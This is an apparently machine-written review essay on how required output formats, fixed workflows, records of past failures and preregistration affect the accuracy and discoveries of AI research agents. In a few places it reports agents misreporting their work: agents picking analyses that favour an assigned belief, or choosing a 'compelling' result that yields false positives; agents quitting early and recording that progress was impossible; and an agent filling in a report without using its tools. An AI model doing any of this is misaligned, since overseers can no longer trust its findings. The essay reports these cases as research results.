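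### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If a format harms performance by interfering with reasoning, a model should do better when it finishes reasoning before it starts on the format, an approach called delayed structure. In 2024, Tam and colleagues tried a version in which the model answered in ordinary language and then converted its answer to the required format. For most models, the results were nearly identical to those for free text, though Llama 3 8B sometimes made mistakes in the conversion.

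Fan asked models to think freely in a first phase and fill in the JSON form in a second, all within one reply. The measure of success was the share of the lost accuracy that this recovered:

recovery = (delayed − simultaneous) ÷ (free-form − simultaneous)

In this batch of runs, Haiku scored 89.0% in free form, 54.3% when it had to reason and format at the same time, and 82.0% with delayed structure. So

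recovery = (82.0 − 54.3) ÷ (89.0 − 54.3) = 27.7 ÷ 34.7 ≈ 80%

With delayed structure, GPT-4o-mini recovered 87% of the performance it lost when a format was required. GPT-4o recovered over 100%, because it did better with delayed structure (58.3%) than in free form (53.0%). Delaying the format can't by itself explain a score above free form, so the two-phase instructions must have helped in some other way, and they may have helped the other models too. For Haiku, raising the token limit alone recovered about as much as delaying the structure.

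Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick separated the two phases more completely. The first call to the model didn't mention a format, and a second call reformatted the answer. Compared with doing both at once, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. They also turned on the models' "thinking" mode, in which a model writes hidden reasoning before its visible reply. This produced larger gains on average but was less reliable, improving results in 43 comparisons and worsening them in 11. Thinking mode also didn't help with writing.

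Across the six open models and three reasoning tasks, the two-call average was above the free-form score in 15 of 18 cases. This is odd because reformatting an answer shouldn't make it more accurate. Either the second call was correcting some of the answers or the formatted ones were easier to score. The difference matters to an overseer because if the second call can correct a wrong answer, it can also make a right one wrong, and the completed form would no longer be a faithful record of what the model first concluded.

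Banerjee and colleagues' program, CRANE, switches between free and constrained writing within a single reply. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker, CRANE enforces the format until the closing marker, and the model then writes freely again. On mathematics problems that required a formula as the answer, tested with nine open models, CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than the better of ordinary free-form reasoning and full constrained decoding. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a similar method that switches only once, when the model finishes reasoning freely and writes a trigger token.

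CRANE's other test shows that constraints can help when a valid format is part of the task. Three models had to translate arguments into formal logic for a theorem-proving program. In free form, only 54% to 71% of their translations were valid enough to run. All three models got more translations right with ordinary constrained decoding, which let them reason in comments, and still more with CRANE. A research agent that writes configuration files or formal proofs is in a similar position, because its output is useless if it doesn't run.

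### Why the studies disagree

Differences between the forms explain some of the contradictions. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that requiring a format did not lower Claude Haiku 4.5's score, while Fan found a 36-point drop on similar problems. But the first study used a simple form with fields for reasoning and an answer, and Fan used a long one with a tight token limit. With Fan's light form, Haiku scored 90%, slightly above its free-form score. GPT-4o followed the same pattern. Its score barely changed with the two-field forms that Yuan and colleagues used, rose two points with Fan's light form, and fell 14 with the long one.

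The form can't be the only cause, because the open-weight models lost accuracy even with simple forms. Training is another plausible cause. In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow complicated schemas. Training it to imitate examples lowered its score on competition mathematics problems answered in JSON from 86% to 64%. With reinforcement learning that rewarded valid output, the score was 88% and success at following schemas rose from 36% to 80%, though the model lost five points on easier mathematics problems. Developers of closed models may have done something similar, but they haven't published enough for anyone to tell.

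So the danger is greatest when a weaker model has to fill in a long form while it is still solving a hard problem. A final research report is less risky because the agent has usually done most of its reasoning by then. There is little reason to think that requiring a field for the number of failed runs would make the research worse. Requiring every message during the work to be a set of fields is much riskier, especially if one of the first fields is for a verdict.

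### Newer models and longer tasks

*Prove What You Can* (November 2026) provides some evidence on more recent small models. Its system for logic problems has models such as Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fill in a detailed form, with a free-text reasoning field at the start of each part. Accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. Only 34 of 4,085 replies needed correction. However, the ordinary version also used a form, with just two fields, so the paper compares more structure with less rather than with none.

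Opus 4.7 is the most capable model in any of these experiments, and there appears to be no controlled test of the format tax on the stronger models released since. There also seems to be no experiment in which agents carry out the same long research project with and without a required format, and the results for short questions may not carry over to such projects. If a format raised the chance of a serious, uncorrected mistake from 0.5% to 1% per step, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one would fall from 61% to 37%. A test with short questions would probably miss a difference of half a percentage point. But an agent can run code and notice that something is wrong, which a model answering an exam question usually can't.

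Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, found a failure in agents that wouldn't show up in short reasoning tests. An agent stopped using its tools when they enforced a JSON schema, and they reproduced this with several open-weight models. These models begin a tool call with a special tag. The tag isn't valid JSON under the schema, so constrained decoding gave it a probability of zero. The agents still produced replies that matched the schema, but without looking anything up. In the invented study, an agent with this problem couldn't run the evaluation but could still fill in all three counts. Li and colleagues fixed the problem by letting the agent use its tools first and enforcing the schema only on the final response.

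Free-form notes don't necessarily help an agent over a long run either. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), agents working on very long computer-security tasks kept stopping early and recording that further progress was impossible, whether or not their running summaries followed a template. These experiments all measure success at tasks with a known goal. A format might also affect which ideas a model comes up with. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports that answers became less varied on average when models used a format such as JSON.

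## Does structure narrow what AI researchers discover?

A format that steers every agent towards the same ideas can make discoveries less likely, even if it doesn't impair their reasoning. Tests with one right answer can't detect this. Some researchers have instead measured how varied models' answers are, and others have compared what teams of agents found with more or less structure.

### Forty-four models name a tree

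For *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech gave the models 31 prompts with no wrong answers, such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word". Each model answered every prompt four times with a single word and four times with the word in a JSON field, though nothing enforced the JSON format.

Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, which is higher the fewer other models give the same answer:

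surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that match)

When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 41% of the time in ordinary replies and 64% of the time in JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The surprisal of "serendipity" fell from about 1.29 bits to 0.64, compared with about 6.6 bits for a word with a 1% share. These surprisal figures are approximate because the full method leaves out a model's own answers and adds one to each count.

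That prompt is an extreme case. Across all 31 prompts, mean surprisal fell from 1.80 bits to 1.58, which is like the share of a typical answer rising from 29% to 33%. The change was statistically significant for only six of the 44 models individually, but all six moved towards the common answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, which had given some of the most unusual answers, fell from 2.63 bits to 1.32. Models that already gave common answers hardly changed.

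Each model repeated itself only slightly more in JSON, giving about 1.6 different answers over four replies to the same prompt, compared with 1.7 in ordinary replies. The main change was that different models agreed with one another more often. A lab that runs ten copies of one model might therefore lose little variety by asking for JSON, but a lab that mixes models to get different ideas could lose some of that variety.

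The effect also depends on the format. This table covers the models that produced each format reliably.

| Format of the reply | Change in mean surprisal, all prompts | Share of "serendipity" when picking any word |
|---|---|---|
| One plain word | – | 41% |
| JSON | −0.22 bits | 64% |
| XML | −0.23 bits | 59% |
| YAML | −0.09 bits (not significant) | 65% |
| CSV | −0.09 bits (not significant) | 52% |
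| Word in square brackets | +0.13 bits | 41% |

Square brackets are a format too, but they made the answers more varied. Parikh suspects that JSON and XML reduce variety mainly because developers train models to use these formats when calling tools. Most of the drop in surprisal came from asking for JSON, and enforcing it during decoding lowered surprisal by only another 0.03 bits.

A format can also replace one habitual answer with another. Claude Fable 5 named cerulean as a colour in all 20 of its JSON replies and in none of its 20 plain-text replies.

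### Habits that come with a format

An earlier study also suggests that models learn habits along with a format. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested chat templates, which are markers that software puts around a conversation, such as one that opens the user's turn, rather than forms for a model to fill in. Developers train chat models with these markers in place. The researchers gave five small models the same instructions with and without the markers, on nine tasks that included finishing stories and inventing news.

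For six of the tasks, they converted every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the responses to each prompt:

diversity = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of responses

Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction, so ten nearly identical responses score close to 0. On one set of short stories, Llama 3 8B's endings scored 0.19 with the chat template and 0.38 without it. The bare instruction produced more variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task.

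Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, increased variety less with the template than without it. Asking the model to be creative closed the gap on some tasks but barely helped with story writing. Neither replacing the markers with meaningless ones nor using plain-text speaker labels restored much variety.

However, when Yun and colleagues generated 32 answers to each of 805 questions and had another model choose the best, the chosen answers were worse with the bare instruction than with the chat template. Some of the extra variety may therefore have come from worse responses. But variety and quality don't have to conflict. When the researchers trained a model without any chat markers, it was about as varied as one given bare instructions, and its best answers beat those of the model with the template.

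A research team can't do much with these results directly, since most agents use a chat template whether they report in prose or JSON. But the results make Parikh's explanation more plausible, because in both studies the formats that reduced variety were ones models had learned to associate with a particular way of answering.

Naming a tree is very different from proposing an experiment. Every tree is an equally good answer, but some research ideas are better than others, and many models may propose the same one because it is sensible. The models in the word survey also answered without reading anything or seeing any results. Even their ordinary replies could contain only one word, so the survey compares two restrictive formats rather than free prose and structure. An agent that considers ten ideas in prose and then copies one into a JSON field might lose no variety, but neither study tested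 this.

### Vague directions and fixed steps

Wen and colleagues' nine Claude agents provide more direct evidence. They scored 0.97 at training a strong model with a weaker model's labels, while the best human-tuned method scored 0.23.

The researchers ran two teams of nine agents. They gave each agent in one team a different starting research direction and gave the other team none. The directions were deliberately vague, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, and each agent worked out its own ideas and experiments from there.

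To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as data filtering, combining several models, and self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. At each point in the run, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the families that the agents were working on:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents working on one family, and the sum covers all the families in use. Entropy is the average surprisal of the agents' choices. If all nine agents try self-training, H is 0. If six try self-training, two combine models and one filters data, H is about 1.2 bits. If each agent works on a different family, H is about 3.2 bits, the maximum for nine agents.

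Without assigned directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families of ideas, especially self-training. When they were given directions, their ideas stayed varied, their scores rose much faster, and their best final score was higher. A small amount of structure therefore widened the search, which makes sense because identical agents with identical instructions are likely to start in similar places.

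However, the experiment compared only one team of each kind. The confidence intervals for entropy come from resampling individual agents, but the agents shared findings and code, so they weren't independent. A few influential early findings could have led a whole team to explore in the same direction. Repeating the experiment with several teams of each kind would show how often this happens.

During development, Wen and colleagues also tried a fixed workflow. The agents had to propose ideas, make a plan, write the code, run a quick test of it, train the model in full and analyse the results, then start again. Agents did worse with this workflow than with none. When an idea depended on an untested assumption, the fixed steps led agents to start full training before they had checked it. Agents that chose their own steps designed a small experiment to test the assumption first.

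In the invented study of the "I don't know" training trick, for example, an agent might first check whether the model is less confident about the questions it gets wrong. If it isn't, the model may have no way to learn when to decline, and the agent could skip the training. An agent following a fixed workflow could run the same check, but only if someone had included it in the workflow.

The developers also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before the research began. The agents did much worse with these than with vague directions. Many of the ideas were again about self-training, and generating more ideas or having models debate them only partly fixed this. Others sounded reasonable but didn't work, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing time instead of changing direction after the first bad results.

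Variety alone didn't guarantee progress, though. The team considered an evolutionary search, which selects and alters ideas based on their scores and can explore neglected ones more. This keeps the ideas varied but doesn't account for why an idea failed. If training fails because of one bad setting, the search might drop the whole approach, whereas an agent can read the log, correct the setting and try again.

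Agents did best when each had a copy of all the shared findings in its own workspace. They could browse the local copies and come across something unexpected, whereas a search tool returned only what they already knew to ask for.

The lessons about workflows, pre-written ideas and sharing all come from development runs that Wen and colleagues did not validate at full scale. They describe the patterns as consistent but don't give scores. Developers also learn and fix problems along the way, so designs they tried later may have had an unfair advantage. The finding about fixed workflows is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the final score of 0.97 might suggest.

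Even without a workflow, the agents had some structure in the form of starting code, a forum and a single score to raise. A varied search guided by one score can still produce a method that works mainly on one kind of data. The Decoder reports that when the researchers transferred the best method to checking mathematics and code, it scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on code.

### Knowing what earlier agents tried

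Liu and colleagues gave agents ARA packages that recorded other agents' dead ends, but didn't tell them where to start. They used five engineering tasks from RE-Bench to test whether this helps agents go beyond existing work.

On each task, two agents started from the same working solution and had up to eight hours and $50 to beat its score. One had the solution's code and a paper-style write-up. The other had an ARA with the same technical content, plus failures and partial successes from about 20 earlier runs. The table shows which agent scored higher.

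| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Get GPT-3.5 to solve programming problems in Rust | With the record | Not tested |
| Train a small chatbot with reinforcement learning | With the record | Not tested |
| Repair a language model with scrambled word data | With the record | Not tested |
| Calculate a conditional running total quickly on a graphics chip | Without the record | With the record |
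| Build a language model without several standard components | Without the record | With the record |

Liu and colleagues report that the record gave Sonnet 4.6 a faster start on all five tasks. The difference is clearest on the Rust task, where the agent with the record began writing a library of Rust solutions after nine minutes, while the other spent over six hours improving its prompts before it had the same idea. But in their own case study of the repair task, they call the agents' first three hours "essentially identical". The benefit there came later, when the agent without the record retried an approach it had already abandoned. On the chatbot task, the record included a warning about training on empty or meaningless replies, but the agent with the record still ran into this problem.

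The agent without the record won the running-total task by converting the numbers to int8, a format that stores each whole number in one byte. The task supplies 100 million numbers at four bytes each, and moving them through memory takes time. After 48 minutes, the agent noticed that the scorer used only whole numbers from −10 to 9, which fit within int8's range of −128 to 127. The conversion and another change together cut the data moving through memory from about 2 GB to 0.5 GB.

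The agent with the record started faster, getting its first score after 11 minutes compared with 37 for the other agent. It thought of int8 after about 40 minutes but mentioned it only once and never tried it. Instead, it kept a design that the record recommended and spent much of its remaining time fixing errors in that design. This is a good example of how earlier work can anchor an agent, although the int8 trick isn't much of a general discovery, because it relies on the scorer's narrow range of inputs and would fail on large numbers. The Rust result has a similar weakness, since the agent improved its score by writing answers itself instead of getting GPT-3.5 to produce them.

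On the restricted language model, having a record widened the search rather than narrowing it, but in an unproductive direction. The Sonnet 4.6 agent with the record listed and tried several alternative designs, but none beat a simpler one. The agent without the record came up with a single variation within the first half hour and tuned it for the rest of the run. It finished with a score of 0.69, compared with 1.02 for the agent with the record (lower is better).

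Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite results. It did better with the record, scoring 0.27 instead of 0.64 on the running total and 0.73 instead of 1.03 on the language model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the older model was less able to find good ideas on its own, so it benefited more from a list of things to try. If so, a record that helps current agents may limit later ones. The researchers propose labeling each entry with the model that produced it, so that later agents can give less weight to limits that applied to older models.

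However, each result comes from one run per agent, with ten runs on Sonnet 4.6 and four on Sonnet 4.5. If every comparison were a coin toss, Sonnet 4.5 would reverse both results a quarter of the time. With the record, Sonnet 4.5 also did better on the language model than Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 may have misused the list, but the difference could just as easily be luck.

The design of the experiment may also have made the record more discouraging. Liu and colleagues filtered out earlier attempts that had beaten the starting solution, so that agents couldn't copy them. This made the comparison fairer, but the record would then show no attempts that had done better, even if some had. Agents cited this apparent limit in their reasoning. The software also reminded them every 15 turns to return to the record. A complete record that agents could consult when they chose might have anchored them less.

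### Removing the starting code

The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities, relied on a more restrictive aid, a "code template" that people wrote for each topic. The template was a working program that ran a simple experiment, and the agent proposed variations on it. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) presents a version without these templates, which were removed because people had to prepare them and they limited the system's autonomy. The paper also describes the first version's experiments as often short-sighted.

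*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can work with or without a code template. With a template, the agent plans up to five experiments and runs them in order. Without one, it starts from a proposal that resembles a paper's abstract and writes its own code. It then goes through four stages: building a working prototype, tuning its settings, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter.

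Within each stage, the agent runs several experiments in parallel and builds on the promising ones, so its attempts form a branching tree. At the end of the stage, a language model picks one attempt as the starting point for the next. Removing the code template gave the agent a wider choice of topics, but it still works through the stages in a fixed order. It can explore more alternatives than before, although a poor choice at the end of one stage affects everything that follows.

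There is little evidence that removing the template led to better discoveries. Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers from the template-free version to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. People had selected the three papers from a larger set, and the team didn't submit any papers from the template-based version for comparison.

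The blogger lovkush, in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, points out that the second version of Sakana's system still takes human-written code as an input when it generates ideas. The code in the examples is generic enough to suit many topics, so it restricts the system much less than before. The post also cites Sakana's note that the second version doesn't necessarily produce better papers and succeeds less often. A good code template seems to make success more likely by keeping the agent close to something that already works, which also limits what it can discover.

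Both versions use fixed forms elsewhere. The template-based version, for instance, records every idea with a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and ratings for interest, novelty and feasibility. Yamada and colleagues say that both versions produce diverse ideas, and the system rejects proposals that are too similar to published work. But they don't compare these ideas with ones written in free prose, so we can't tell from their work whether the loss of variety in one-word answers also affects research proposals.

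### Making agents stay with their own ideas

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, found that agents sometimes benefit from less freedom to change direction. They worry about the "streetlight effect", the tendency to study whatever is easiest, as if searching for lost keys only under a streetlight. An agent without a score to guide it may drop a hard question for an easy one and then argue that the easy one is important.

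Station is a shared environment for six agents that run on models from three companies. The agents choose their own topics, run experiments and read one another's papers. New agents work alone for their first 20 rounds, which should give them time to form their own ideas before they see the others'.

Du and Chung added two rules for open-ended research. After a short warm-up, each agent must propose a direction to a supervising agent and stay with it for a fixed period unless something exceptional happens. Every 50 rounds, agents must also stop and consider whether human researchers would find their work important and whether they are about to give up too early. GPT-5.5 writes these reflections, even for agents running on other models.

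To test the system, they took research questions from three recent conference papers, hid the findings and blocked internet access. They split each paper's main results into 10 to 12 findings and counted how many the agents rediscovered. They compared the system against OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one agent delegates work to others, and AI Scientist-v2 with three different models.

| Research question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
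|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing AI make internal plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent neural networks store information over time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The systems had similar amounts of experiment time, but they differed in too many ways for this table to isolate the effect of any one rule. Du and Chung therefore repeated the game-playing task three times without the commitment rule or the reflections. Station's score fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average research project shortened from 67.0 to 55.5 rounds. Agents still identified what the game-playing AI represented internally, but they were less likely to then change those representations and observe how the AI's behaviour changed.

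The two rules seem to have helped, though the test can't separate their effects. Even without them, Station scored far higher than the other systems on this task, so most of its advantage came from something else. That might be the mix of models, the shared papers or each agent's freedom to choose a topic. Records from the other systems suggest that poor early choices about what to measure hindered their later experiments.

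In one example of how the reflections could help, an agent had been studying how the game-playing AI tracks walls, which never move and have little to do with planning. After a reflection, it applied the same method to the boxes the AI has to push, returning to the main question. Agents deepened or validated their existing work after 71.7% of reflections, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have done so anyway.

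Under this measure of success, an agent also gets no credit for finding something important that differs from the original paper. Du and Chung therefore asked a researcher who co-wrote the game-playing paper to rate 24 proposals that didn't overlap with it. The researcher gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they concentrated on minor details. Chung also co-wrote that paper, and a single rater close to the original work may undervalue other approaches. Still, the ratings suggest that an agent can persist with its own idea even when the idea isn't worth the effort.

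Station did produce at least one apparently new result. On a separate task, its agents studied how one model can pass a trait, such as a preference for cats, to a student model through training data that contains only numbers. Transfer failed when the student's add-on for learning from the data was large and covered every layer. The agents found that transfer worked again when they trained the add-on only in the early layers. Du and Chung believe this is a new finding and confirmed that it applies to other traits. They ran the task only once and searched the output by hand for interesting results, so the run doesn't show how often such discoveries occur.

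### Prescribing ideas and dividing the search

Station's commitment rule seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' experience that agents do worse when they commit to specific ideas in advance. But Station's agents chose their own directions after a warm-up, whereas Claude wrote the ideas in Wen and colleagues' work before anyone ran an experiment. The tasks also gave different feedback. When a reliable score shows that an idea is failing, dropping it quickly saves time. Without a score, a difficult idea and a bad one can look the same for a long time, so a rule against giving up early is more useful.

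The timing and purpose of structure therefore seem to matter more than the amount. The fixed workflow and pre-written ideas narrowed the search because they settled what an agent would do before it had learned anything from the experiments. Human-written starting code also narrowed it by tying the agent to one topic. Separate starting directions widened it by spreading agents out. Station's rules made the search deeper, which led to a wider range of findings even though the agents had less freedom to switch topics.

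The failure records are harder to classify, since they anchored an agent to one design on one task and led it to try too many on another. These results are a reason to be careful about showing the records to the next agent, but they don't rule out keeping them, since an overseer can read about every failed experiment without giving that list to agents that are looking for new ideas. None of these experiments tested whether a fixed final report changes what agents discover, and an agent might explore differently if it knew from the start which fields it would have to fill.

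## Does fixing a plan in advance suppress unexpected findings?

Preregistration is a narrower commitment than a fixed workflow. Researchers write down a hypothesis and how they will test it before they see any results, and they usually file the dated plan in a public registry. This guards against false discoveries, but critics worry that researchers who have promised to test one thing may pay less attention to everything else and so miss real discoveries.

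### Why the order matters

Suppose the training trick in the invented study does nothing. The agent sorts the 1,000 test questions into 20 topics and tests each topic for a drop in false answers at the 5% level. This means that it calls a drop significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is

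1 − (1 − α)^m = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

where α is the 5% threshold and m is the number of tests. For 100 tests, according to *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025), the chance is over 99%.

Suppose the significant topic is dates. If the agent named dates before running any test, its risk of a false positive was 5%. If it ran all 20 tests and then picked dates, its risk of at least one false positive was 64%. The data and the p-value for dates are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which case occurred without a record of what the agent planned.

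The agent could instead divide the threshold by the number of tests. Requiring each topic to pass at 0.25% brings the overall risk back to just under 5%. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) builds this correction into an agent that refines a hypothesis in several steps. But the correction works only if somebody knows how many tests the agent ran, and even a single choice can distort a result.

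Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, give an example in which an agent chooses between two analyses. It picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is that analysis's p-value, so it favours the first analysis when the result looks good. If there is no real effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the first analysis half the time. When it does, the chance of a false positive at the 5% level is

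(0.05 − 0.05²/2) ÷ 0.5 = 9.75%

which is almost double the advertised rate.

### Accepting a study before its results exist

In a registered report, a journal reviews the research question and methods before the researchers collect any data. If it approves the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors follow the plan. *Practical routes to preregistration* traces the format to the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and counts over 300 journals that now offer it. Authors can make only minor changes to an approved plan, and only with the editor's permission. The promise to publish gives them less reason to hunt for a positive result.

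Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 56% of the registered reports did not support their main hypothesis, compared with 4% of the ordinary papers.

The format may not explain all of this gap. Scheel and colleagues looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper, and researchers may put their successes first in ordinary papers. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) reports that only three journals supplied papers of both kinds. Researchers also choose the format themselves, and may choose it more often when they doubt the hypothesis.

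O'Mahony's own comparison addresses some of these problems by matching 170 registered reports with 340 ordinary papers from the same journals and period, and by counting every hypothesis.

| | Registered reports | Ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of hypotheses at least partly supported | 46% | 78% |
| Papers that include exploratory analysis | 75% | 57% |
| Papers that directly repeat another team's study | 28% | 3% |

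The gap in supported hypotheses is smaller here but still large. Part of it may come from the repeated studies in the last row, since people often repeat studies whose results they doubt.

A failed prediction is an unexpected finding, and registered reports contain far more of these than ordinary papers do. The second row concerns discoveries that nobody was looking for. Registered reports include more exploratory analysis than ordinary papers, which suggests that a fixed plan doesn't stop researchers from exploring. However, the difference may partly reflect better labelling. Researchers can explore just as much for an ordinary paper and then write as though they had predicted what they found, a habit Medawar criticized. O’Mahony found some signs of this in 12 ordinary papers and none in 12 registered reports, but those samples are tiny.

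*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study by Soderberg and colleagues (2021) in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics, some by the same authors and some from the same journals. The researchers rated each paper on 19 criteria, eight of them before they knew the results. The registered reports scored much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis, and about the same for novelty and creativity. The ordinary papers didn't score higher on any criterion.

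This is reassuring, but 29 registered reports are too few to rule out a modest loss of creativity. The Center for Open Science promotes the format, but its *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021) calls the study observational. Researchers with a question that is hard to plan for probably submit it as an ordinary paper, so the study can't show what would happen if they had to use a registered report. A randomised trial could deal with this self-selection, and the *NSF Science of Science Proposal* (2022) outlines one.

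### The finding that nobody could have planned

A plan can only cover questions somebody has already thought of. In the invented study, an agent discovers the problem with dates by reading fifty false answers, and no plan would have included a check for dates. Arcadia Impact's agents did their best work on backdoors after they abandoned the measure the team had chosen.

Supporters reply that preregistration allows exploration as long as the report labels it. A registered report can include unplanned analyses at the second stage, and readers then know to treat those results as leads. The agent could report that the trick seems to work on dates, mark this as exploratory, and register a new test on new questions about dates.

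This mostly answers the objection, but the second test takes time and new data, and some fields have only one dataset. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that researchers recommend preregistration overall but report more stress and longer projects. A plan can also come too early. O'Mahony cites an argument by Scheel and others that psychologists need to do more exploratory work before they can write hypotheses precise enough to test. Registered reports don't seem to have solved this, since on average about 69% of their hypotheses were clearly identifiable, compared with 68% in ordinary papers. A vague hypothesis lets authors decide afterwards what counts as support.

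### Departures from the plan

Researchers often depart from their plans without telling readers. *A manifesto for reproducible science* cites a study of clinical trials, only 13% of which reported exactly the outcomes they had registered. Most of the publications left out registered outcomes and added new ones. In a set of psychology experiments with public plans and data, about 40% of the published reports omitted at least one experimental condition, and about 70% omitted at least one measured outcome. The omitted outcomes were more likely to be negative. These figures are about a decade old, and practice may have improved since.

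A plan in a registry therefore gives little protection if nobody compares it with the paper. *A guide for social science journal editors on easing into open science* points out that the registered report process includes this comparison, because the reviewers of the final paper also have the approved plan.

Changing a plan can be legitimate. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of using language models to grade agents, lists every change with its date and what the researchers had already seen. Some changes were trivial, such as restarting after a server failure. In a more substantial one, the researchers noticed patterns in a dataset they had already analysed and registered two new hypotheses before they had two other datasets. They could then test an unexpected finding on new data without pretending to have predicted it. The dates come from a private repository, though, so outsiders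 can't verify them as easily as dates in a public registry.

Agents also depart from plans by accident, as Claude Fable 5 did when it left out four planned experiments. A program that compared the results with a locked copy of the plan would have caught the omission immediately.

### What an agent can try overnight

Human researchers rarely have time to try hundreds of analyses, but agents do. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent tried 100 analyses of a dataset in about 15 minutes, for $1.68. At that rate, an agent could try 3,200 analyses in eight hours for about $54. Correcting for that many tests by dividing the 5% significance threshold by 3,200 gives about 0.0016%, which many real effects would fail to meet. This correction would be too strict, since many of the analyses would be nearly identical, but it shows how much stronger the evidence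 from an unplanned search can need to be.

Miao and colleagues gave some agents the belief that immigration weakens support for the welfare state and others the opposite belief, then told them all to analyse the data rigorously. The two groups tended to reach opposite conclusions, and the gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Across four such questions, 86% of the agents' reports passed an AI review for major errors. Specifying in advance which quantity to estimate left a similar gap, presumably because the agents could still choose the sample, the statistical model and what to adjust for. To prevent this kind of bias, a plan has to fix those choices too.

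According to the agents' logs, the two groups got nearly the same results in the first round of ten analyses. The gap opened after that, and each agent tended to choose a final result that suited its assigned belief. When people do the research, nobody else normally sees the analyses they discard, which is one of the main reasons for preregistration. An overseer can count an agent's discarded analyses, or check whether the reported result is unusual among them. But the overseer can't tell from the log of one session whether a person started ten sessions and kept the best.

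Gunsilius and colleagues measured how misleading an agent's chosen result can be. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and asked GPT-6-Luna for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. The programme had no effect in some simulations and raised employment after 12 months in others. The table shows how often each method gave a significant result.

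| | No effect | Employment up 6.2 points | Employment up 9.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's reported result | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| The same analysis on new data | 4–6% | 68% | 98% |
| Agent's result after a correction | 2% | 49% | 88% |
| Test of employment planned in advance | 5% (by design) | 79% | 99% |

The first column shows that the agent's analyses were sound but its choice of which one to report was not, because the same code gave false positives at about the normal rate on new data. The prompt had asked the agent to discuss the exploratory nature of its finding, so labelling such a finding exploratory doesn't make its p-value meaningful. Other models searched less aggressively. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time when there was no effect.

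To correct the agent's result, the researchers reset the agent and rerun it on many small random samples of the data. They then estimate how much more often it chooses the same analysis when that analysis looks good:

λ = P(agent chooses it, given a p-value at least as small) ÷ P(agent chooses it)

The corrected p-value is the reported one multiplied by λ. In the simulations without an effect, λ was between 17 and 19 for a typical analysis, so a reported p-value of 0.01 would become nearly 0.2. The method requires hundreds of reruns per finding, and it misses many real effects.

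The planned test in the last row did best, but only because the researchers already knew which outcome would change. If they had planned to test food insecurity, they would have missed the effect on employment. The approach in the second row may be the most useful for a research team. An agent that explored freely and then repeated its chosen analysis on new data found the smaller effect 68% of the time, without being told where to look. This takes twice as much data, but more data is often easy to get in AI research because a team can write more test questions or train more copies of a model.

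Agents don't always search for a result they have reason to favor. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two coding agents to choose whichever defensible result best matched a hypothesis. The agents' estimates barely changed, although one agent became more likely to declare the hypothesis supported. Kirgis and colleagues also found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in their two projects.

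### Plans that agents write

Nobody seems to have published a trial that compares agents with and without a preregistered plan and counts their true and false discoveries. Most of the literature from 2025 and 2026 consists of proposals. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), for example, proposes that AI scientists register every hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before testing it.

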